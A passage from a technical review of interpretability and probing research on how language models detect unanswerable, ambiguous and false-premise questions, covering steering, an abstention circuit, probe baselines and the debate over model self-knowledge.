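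In Mistral-7B, steering changed 33% to 44% more replies than the random direction did, for both kinds of prompt and in both subjects. Steering worked about as well on code for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B. It was less reliable on mathematics, because strong steering often made the models write nonsense, and Qwen3-14B failed both ways. These figures use the best of four steering strengths for each test. The labels came mainly from a language model, and a human author reviewed only the uncertain ones.

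The direction therefore affects what some models write, and a random direction doesn't explain the effect. But making a model call a valid calculation invalid doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to catch invalid ones. The steering results for Lavi and colleagues' direction have the same limitation.

The effect was weaker for questions about a passage. When Du and Hu computed a direction from SQuAD 2.0 questions and added it for answerable ones, the increase was only 4 to 24 points. They couldn't test the opposite case, because the four models had said that the passage lacked the answer for at most four of the unanswerable questions.

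### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of open questions with no definitive answer.

They began with a list of tokens that can start an abstention. The *commit-abstain margin* is the highest raw score of any other token minus the highest score of a token on the list:

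$$\Delta = z_{\text{commit}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A margin of zero or above predicts that the model will start an answer. This prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but zero was often the wrong threshold. In one test, the margin favored answering for 29.6% of unanswerable questions and abstaining for 32.0% of answerable ones. With these prompts, the models were therefore about as prone to unnecessary abstention as to unsupported answers.

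Each layer contains several *attention heads*, the parallel copies of the attention calculation, and an *MLP sublayer*, a small network that processes each token separately. The final hidden state is the sum of what all these components add, so the margin is also approximately a sum:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ is the sum of the remaining terms. If three components contribute +2.0, +1.5 and −1.0, and $\kappa$ is zero, the margin is +2.5 and the model answers.

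To find the components that matter, the researchers attached a gate to each one, a multiplier between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. Most gates opened in the first run and closed in the second. Components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close are "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open are "abstention-promoting". Together these components form the circuit, a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

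The labels are misleading. By the researchers' own derivation, a gate tends to open if its component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Three invented components show what follows:

| Component | Contribution, answerable | Contribution, unanswerable | Gate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | Stays open | Commitment-promoting |
| B | −3 | −1 | Stays closed | Abstention-promoting |
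| C | 2 | 2 | Follows the pressure | None |

Component A pushes the model to abstain exactly when the question is unanswerable, yet Nguyen and colleagues label it "commitment-promoting". Component B pushes the model to abstain mainly when the question is answerable. They acknowledge that their labels reflect how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, rather than whether that contribution favors answering or abstaining.

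This also helps explain a result that the researchers call counterintuitive. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components should have made the models abstain more, but 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components, so the commitment-promoting components evidently carry much of the information about which questions are unanswerable. Removing the "abstention-promoting" components also produced more answers but lowered AUROC by only 0.03, so these components mostly shift the margin up or down for all questions.

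Amplifying the "abstention-promoting" components to up to three times their normal strength had a similar effect. Wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Lowering the threshold for abstaining would produce the same kind of trade-off.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the overall pattern as early commitment followed by a correction that is too weak. When they added up the contributions layer by layer, the total favored answering until about 80% of the way through the model, even on questions where the model went on to abstain. The total dropped for those questions only after that point. This timing doesn't depend on the labels. But the total counts only each component's direct effect on the final scores, and early layers also affect those scores by changing what later layers compute.

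A small neural network that used the separate contributions of the circuit's components had an average AUROC of 0.864 on the test questions, compared with 0.782 for the margin. A network that used the same number of components from outside the circuit had about 0.76. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, mostly because unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%. The circuit therefore helped more with unnecessary abstention than with hallucinated answers, the failure named in the paper's subtitle, "Why Language Models Hallucinate Instead of Abstaining".

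### Familiar names

An earlier explanation concerns questions about people, places and works that a model may not know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features in the middle layers that were active almost only on known subjects, and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. One feature is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

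These features came from the base model but also affected the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made the model decline far less often. The feature seems to work partly by weakening the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. Effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

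In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features influence one another on particular prompts. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologized when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. After the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

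Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous deep-learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several features for known names and answers were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. In this case, the model probably treated a familiar name as a known answer, rather than marking the question as unanswerable and answering anyway.

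Lindsey and colleagues warn that their explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstaining is the default, and recognizing a name switches it off. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, the early contributions favor answering, and abstention comes late. Both accounts may be right, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of questions. Names matter less when a passage must supply the answer. A model that recognizes "NBA" might suppress its "can't answer" features even though the soccer paragraph lacks the date, but these experiments don't include that kind of question.

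### Ambiguous questions

A model may also detect a problem only when asked about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested this on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. The study didn't examine hidden states, so "knowing" here means what the models reported when asked.

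When answering ambiguous questions, no model asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 0.3% of the time. When asked whether the questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 correctly said yes for 75.5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it when answering.

But GPT-4.1 also labeled 51.8% of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 62%. The other models scored between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. Some of these judgments may be defensible, because human annotators can miss an ambiguity. Still, a model that labels most questions as ambiguous does a poor job of distinguishing the two classes, and it would annoy users if it asked for clarification every time.

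Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers and made clarifying questions even rarer. It also made most models more likely to judge questions unambiguous. GPT-4o's accuracy in these judgments fell from 80.3% to 62.4% on ambiguous questions and rose from 38.1% to 64.2% on unambiguous ones. The passages changed how readily it called a question ambiguous more than how well it distinguished the two classes, much like the threshold errors in yes/no verdicts.

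### A decodable difference may not be recognition

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the margin separates the two kinds of question better than chance, the hidden states must carry information about answerability. This is mathematically true, but it doesn't show that the model has detected which questions are unanswerable. The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, and the passage and question in the prompt already determine whether the answer is there, so a plain copy of the prompt would carry the same information. Du and Hu state that by "the model knows" they mean only that a simple linear method can find the signal.

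The results by category suggest that some of the signal is simpler than recognizing that a question is unanswerable. For division by zero, the direction had an AUROC of at least 0.970 in all eight models with results by category. For the greatest common divisor of an irrational number such as π, it was 1.000 in every model. The problem is visible in the wording of these prompts, so a probe can succeed by detecting that wording. Seeing that a matrix has no inverse takes a calculation, and AUROC for those questions ranged from 0.552 to 0.958. It ranged from 0.674 to 0.870 for undefined trigonometric functions and from 0.625 to 0.892 for Python methods that don't exist.

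The cotangent of −540° and `(1).startswith("1")` belong to the last two categories. Du and Hu's main examples of models recognizing that a question is unanswerable but answering anyway therefore come from the categories where it is least certain that models recognize this. A model that answers "0" for the cotangent may not have worked out that −540° is a multiple of 180°.

The impossibility direction and the direction for pointing out invalid prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.40. Because this is positive, the impossible prompts that the models answered must score lower on the impossibility direction, on average, than those they called invalid. This also suggests that at least part of the failure may be weak detection. The difference in scores could also come from the mix of categories, if models object to division by zero more often than to undefined cotangents.

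Comparing prompts within one category would help separate these explanations. If the undefined cotangents that a model answers score as high on the direction as those it calls undefined, the signal was present and something later in the model failed to use it. If they score lower, the model probably didn't detect the problem.

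## What the classifier detects: question wording, answerability or knowledge

A direction that separates division by zero from ordinary division may only register the zero in the prompt. A high AUROC can therefore lead to three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The label is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the hidden states.
2. The model uses the information, so changing it would change the reply.
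3. The model knows that the question is unanswerable.

Something can carry information without knowing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives everyday examples, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. Similarly, information can be decodable from a model even if the model doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. The philosopher Harding therefore proposes stricter criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarizes. A system represents something only if it uses the information for its task and the representation can be wrong, so that it can explain the system's failures.

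Erasing or adding a direction tests the second claim. Researchers have no agreed test for the third, but at a minimum, the signal should persist when the wording and topic of the questions change, and it should differ from the signal for a fact that the model never learned.

### Random labels as a control

Even the first claim needs a control, because a flexible classifier can learn almost any label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to tag each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. They then built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

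| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes appear equally accurate on parts of speech. But the large network learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

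Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of each word, which is easier to recover there.

Later work criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity to memorize.

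Words recur, so a probe can memorize their tags in training and use them in testing, but whole questions rarely recur. If each question had its own random label, a probe would do no better than chance on new questions, however much it had memorized. A probe trained on the real labels would then look highly selective even if it detected only the typical vocabulary of unanswerable questions.

The random labels therefore have to follow the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the suspected shortcut was a hidden state's position in the written reasoning, because success rates differed by position. One control shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC averaged 0.28 higher than the control's in a Llama model and 0.26 higher in a Qwen model, so position alone didn't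 explain the real probes' scores.

To check a probe for unanswerable questions, a researcher could shuffle the labels within each source and train a control probe on them. On SelfAware, shuffling would change almost nothing, because the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. The control probe would do nearly as well as the real one, which would show that the real probe may be detecting a question's source instead of its answerability.

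### What the words alone give away

A bag-of-words baseline tests for a shortcut more directly. It is usually a logistic regression whose input records which words a question contains but not their order. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what hidden states add to a baseline. If the baseline uses word counts, this means training one classifier on the counts and another on the counts and hidden states together, then comparing their performance.

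Research on hallucinated answers contains an extreme example of the problem. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) studied HaluEval, a popular test set whose prompts include both a correct answer and a made-up one. A score that only compared the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98.

In two other datasets, the model writes its own answer, and the wording score was at chance. Without that shortcut, detection can still be strong, as on HaluBench, where supervised probes on hidden states averaged 0.879 across 12 models, or near chance, as on RAGTruth, where all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

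### Probes and word counts on SelfAware

Wagner made this comparison for unanswerable questions, using five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered about 300 SelfAware questions, half of them unanswerable. Wagner recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token and two measures of *answer confidence*: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. Wagner then trained separate logistic regressions on the hidden state and on the two confidence measures, with the same training and test questions for both.

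Wagner also asked the models directly. The P(IK) score here comes from a yes/no prompt, "Can you correctly answer the following question?", without the training that Kadavath and colleagues used. P(True) comes from asking the model about its answer after it has given one. The table gives the AUROC for separating unanswerable from answerable questions.

| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
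|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Question words | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| P(IK) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Answer confidence | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The word baseline uses no language model, so its score is the same in every column. That score, 0.87, covers most of the gap between guessing and the probes' scores. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, and a classifier can recognize philosophical questions from their vocabulary. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* originally used the dataset to test 20 models and concluded that they have an intrinsic capacity for self-knowledge, but a model that merely treated philosophical-sounding questions with caution would also do well.

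The remaining gap between 0.87 and 0.98 might not reflect answerability either. A bag-of-words classifier treats each word separately and cannot use words absent from its training questions. Hidden states tend to be similar for words with related meanings, so a probe trained on questions about the soul may also recognize questions about the afterlife. A text classifier that treated related words similarly might close much of the gap.

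P(IK) varies greatly between models and is lowest for the largest one. Wagner used only one prompt wording. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?* that tiny changes to a prompt can considerably change the knowledge gaps that such methods detect. Some of the variation may therefore come from how each model responds to Wagner's wording.

To test for a signal beyond vocabulary, Wagner used the same templates to write questions about real and invented countries. For Gemma, the only model in this test, a probe trained on SelfAware separated the real-country questions from the invented-country ones with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the country questions and tested on SelfAware scored 0.64. The two sets of unanswerable questions have no vocabulary in common, so these results are better evidence of a shared signal than the 0.98.

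### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

To separate missing knowledge from unanswerability, Wagner divided the questions into three classes: answerable questions that the model got right, answerable questions that it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. These are the average scores for Gemma, in standardized units:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
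| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Answer confidence is high when the model answers correctly and low when it answers wrongly or the question is unanswerable. It is slightly higher for unanswerable questions than for wrong answers, but the difference is within the margin of error. The probe instead groups correct and wrong answers together, far from unanswerable questions. The other four models show nearly the same pattern.

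Answer confidence therefore mostly reflects whether an attempt succeeded, and the probe reflects whether the question belongs to the answerable set. This distinction matters when choosing how to respond. Ren, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond "I Don’t Know"* that an ambiguous question calls for clarification, while a gap in the model's abilities may call for an outside tool.

The probe could have grouped wrong answers with correct ones because its training labels counted both as "answerable". Wagner checked this by training new probes only on unanswerable questions and questions the model answered correctly. These probes still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. On a scale where unanswerable questions average 0 and correctly answered questions average 1, wrongly answered questions averaged between 0.71 and 0.85.

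This result makes it unlikely that the SelfAware probe mainly detects missing knowledge, because the models apparently also lacked the knowledge to answer the questions they got wrong. The probe could still be detecting wording. The questions a model got right and those it got wrong come from the same answerable set, so a classifier that recognized only the style of a question would also group them together. Running the word baseline on all three classes would test this.

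Hidden states also contain information about correctness, but extracting it requires a separately trained probe. Wagner's probes for correctness had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.59 on the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 on the other three.

### False premises from a single source

All of CREPE's questions come from one Reddit forum and a similar period, and about a quarter rest on a false premise. Wagner used 500 of these and 500 sound questions. A new prompt asked the model directly whether the question rests on a false or mistaken premise. The scores were much lower than on SelfAware:

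| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Question words | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Asking about the premise | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
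| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Answer confidence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question was sound helped, but even with a better threshold, this wouldn't have performed as well as the probes. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, put the average probability that a question was sound at 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false premises.

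With about 250 test questions of each kind, a score near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05. The logistic probe's lead of 0.04 over the best prompt for Gemma and for the 14B model could therefore be due to chance. The difference of means leads by more, scoring 0.08 to 0.17 above the best prompt for each model. But both classifiers learned from labelled questions, while the prompts included no examples and were each tried in only one wording.

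The probe trained on SelfAware does almost as well on CREPE as the logistic probe trained on CREPE itself, which suggests that the two datasets share some signal. The study doesn't include the natural comparison, a word classifier trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE.

Wagner calls the word baseline a "surface bound", but its score of 0.59 is only a lower limit on how well a classifier could do from the text alone. A stronger text classifier might, for instance, use Reddit users' frequent phrasing of misconceptions as "why do" questions about surprising claims. Still, this result is better evidence than those on SelfAware that hidden states carry information beyond vocabulary. The information is only moderately useful, which fits the weak results of Lavi and colleagues' directions on CREPE.

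### Deciding when to challenge a premise

A probe with an AUROC near 0.7 can still improve a model's replies. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE that the probe had not seen in training. With an ordinary prompt, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When Wagner prompted them to point out any false assumption instead of answering, they challenged most of the false premises but also most of the sound ones, for example by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic.

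Wagner then used the probe to choose which 35% of questions would get the second prompt, and compared this with a random choice. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model challenged.

| When the second prompt is used | Llama, false premise | Llama, sound | Qwen, false premise | Qwen, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| Random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

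By the usual definition, the probe raises the precision of Llama's challenges from 56% to 75% on this balanced test, although Wagner says that it roughly triples precision. With CREPE's natural mix, in which a quarter of the premises are false, precision would rise from about 30% to 50%. But with the probe, the model misses 58% of the false premises instead of 26%.

The test shows that the probe chooses better than chance, but it doesn't show that hidden states are necessary. Wagner could have chosen the 35% using the model's own answer to the premise question, which had an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama, against 0.73 for the probe.

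Many of the challenges were also poor. Wagner used a language-inference model, which judges whether one text supports another, to compare the replies with CREPE's reference corrections. With the second prompt always on, the inference model accepted the correction for 47% of the false-premise questions with Llama and 61% with Qwen. Some of the rejected replies gave confident but wrong corrections, and others were correct but rejected by mistake.

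### Separate limits for two kinds of error

Because answer confidence and answerability differ, Wagner proposes a rule that shows the user the model's answer only if each score meets its own threshold. The rule may let through at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable questions. It also withholds some correct answers, and the share that still reaches the user is its *coverage*.

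Certifying a budget takes three separate sets of questions. Wagner trained the scores and chose the thresholds on the first set, counted errors on the second, and measured coverage on the third. The count on the second set gives an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, Llama's rule let through none of 41 unanswerable questions. If the true rate were $r$, this would happen with probability $(1-r)^{41}$, which falls to 5% at $r = 0.07$. The limit is therefore 7%, well within the budget.

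For Llama, all four rules that Wagner tried met both budgets:

| Rule | Upper limit, unanswerable | Upper limit, wrong answers | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 7% | 24% | 5 of 16 |
| Answerability threshold | 7% | 31% | 7 of 16 |
| Both thresholds | 7% | 38% | 12 of 16 |
| Learned combination of the scores | 7% | 38% | 13 of 16 |

A single threshold on confidence must be very strict to exclude unanswerable questions, so it also discards most correct answers. Using both scores keeps many more of them. The learned combination keeps the most, but Wagner prefers two thresholds because they show which score caused a rejection.

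These counts are small, and the two-threshold rule met both budgets on only two of the five models. Wagner repeated the whole procedure for four models on 100 random splits of the questions. Llama passed on 68 splits, with an average coverage of 59% rather than 75%. The other three passed on 18 to 32. The budget for wrong answers is also very loose, and no model met any of the stricter ones Wagner tried.

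On CREPE, a rule with one threshold on the probe could let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. The rules for four of the five models met this limit, and they let through 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions in the test set. But they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions, too few for an assistant to be of much use.

### Predicting correct answers from the question alone

Wagner's probes for correctness used few questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also probed for correctness, on a much larger scale. All their questions have answers, so their probe measures something closer to knowledge than to answerability.

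One study gave six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters up to 60,000 trivia questions, saved the hidden state at the end of each question, and checked whether the model's answer was correct. Its probe is the difference-of-means direction between the hidden states for questions the model got right and those for questions it got wrong. The study chose the probe's layer using 10,000 trivia questions reserved for that purpose.

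For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. The embeddings capture a question's meaning much better than word counts do, but contain nothing from inside the model under study. They also asked each model for its confidence. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models. The probes and text classifiers were trained only on trivia.

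| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

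On new trivia questions, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The topic and wording of a question are therefore enough to predict fairly well whether a model will get it right. On other kinds of factual question, the probe beat the text classifier for every model, except for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that isn't in the text. But their comparison uses a difference of means for the probe and a logistic regression for the text classifier in the table. Lavi and colleagues found that a difference of means often generalizes better to new data, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the choice of classifier. Testing a difference of means on the text embeddings would show whether it does.

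The probe trained on trivia works on sums such as 5 plus 2 but is close to chance on the word problems in GSM8K. Probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on other questions from it, so hidden states seem to contain some information about success on word problems, but the trivia probe doesn't transfer to them. About 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust probe and 2,560 worked as well as the full set, but the score on GSM8K stayed near chance however many were used.

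Among Mistral 7B's correct answers to the birth-year questions, the trivia probe gave the highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and those questions had the lowest scores. The researchers interpret the probe's direction as a measure of confidence, but it might also largely reflect how familiar the subject is.

### The case against self-knowledge

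If probes respond to familiarity, they should fail when a model makes a mistake about something familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which they first posted as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*.

A model that has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago can use it to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly. The same link can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. Cheang and colleagues call this error an *associated hallucination*. An *unassociated hallucination* is a guess that depends little on the subject, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person unfamiliar to the model.

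To tell associated hallucinations from unassociated ones, they blocked the model's attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated ones.

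They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

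Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The last row supports a simpler version of this idea, because counting page views, with no access to the model, detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do.

Training the model to refuse had a similar limit. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors only to 33%.

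Some of this contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues divided the errors. They sorted errors by how strongly each depended on the subject, using correct answers as the standard, so the associated errors resemble correct answers by design. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but add that directly disrupting the hidden states, a test they had not used to sort the errors, also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways.

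Associated errors are only 16% of Llama's errors in this dataset, but they are more common for well-known subjects. Among the most-viewed subjects, they made up about 29% of errors (14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors). Users probably ask about well-known subjects more often than such subjects would appear in a random sample from a database.

### Replies to the sceptics

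The original title does not follow from these measurements. A person who misremembers Obama's birthplace as Chicago has a false belief and is unaware of any gap in their knowledge. Unassociated errors are closer to what "not knowing" usually means, and the probes detect them with an AUROC of up to 0.93.

Evidence also suggests that models use this signal. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) cites experiments by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues as evidence that mechanisms for detecting missing knowledge cause many refusals. In its own test, on synthetic questions that a model should decline, models made up answers more often when a linear formula could approximate the relation between subject and answer, perhaps because such a formula easily yields a plausible answer for any subject.

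The best reply comes from comparing different answers to the same question, since the familiarity of the subject is then constant. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method for scoring answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

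Pairing each of two phrasings of the correct answer with each of three wrong answers gives six pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in five of them, $K$ is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. They compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best output score for all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never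 produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A probe that responded only to the subject couldn't do this, because the subject is the same for every answer. But the probe, unlike the output scores, was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four topics, so it could have learned, for example, which names are typical of record labels. Xi and colleagues' probe was also weak at comparing answers to one question.

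Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, provide evidence for both sides. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that detectors flag replies that express doubt more often than they flag confident errors. This supports the sceptics, because some of a detector's apparent success comes from cases where the model has already admitted uncertainty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for instance, counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, and their probe gave those questions its lowest scores. But Kim and colleagues also found that signals from hidden states were more informative than signals from the output for errors that persisted through every rewording of the question.

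Both sides of this dispute study questions that have answers. Gekhman and colleagues' $K$ isn't defined for an unanswerable question, because there is no correct answer to rank. If Cheang and colleagues' explanation is right and the probe detects recall, it should flag questions about invented countries but miss many false premises about familiar things. This may be one reason scores are much lower on CREPE than on SelfAware.

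The NBA question with the soccer paragraph would be a more direct test. If the model can recall the answer, 1979, a probe that detects recall should classify the question as answerable, while a probe that detects whether the passage contains the answer should classify it as unanswerable. Researchers could take questions that their passages don't answer and compare a probe's scores on those the model can answer from memory with its scores on those it can't. If only the questions the model can't answer score high, the probe is detecting missing knowledge.

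## Performance on new datasets, in conversations and as a live filter

Researchers usually test a probe on questions from the same dataset it was trained on. An assistant's users ask other kinds of questions, often over several messages, and a probe helps them only if it improves the replies they receive. In October 2026, Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on new datasets, in conversations and as a live filter. They used six open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

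### Transfer between datasets

The team chose two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. The unanswerable questions in SUM and UMWP lack necessary information, those in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue come with a passage that lacks it, and those in SelfAware and KUQ have answers that nobody knows. Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable.

For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state of the last prompt token. They then applied it to the other datasets without changing its weights or the averages used for standardizing.

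| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average per model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

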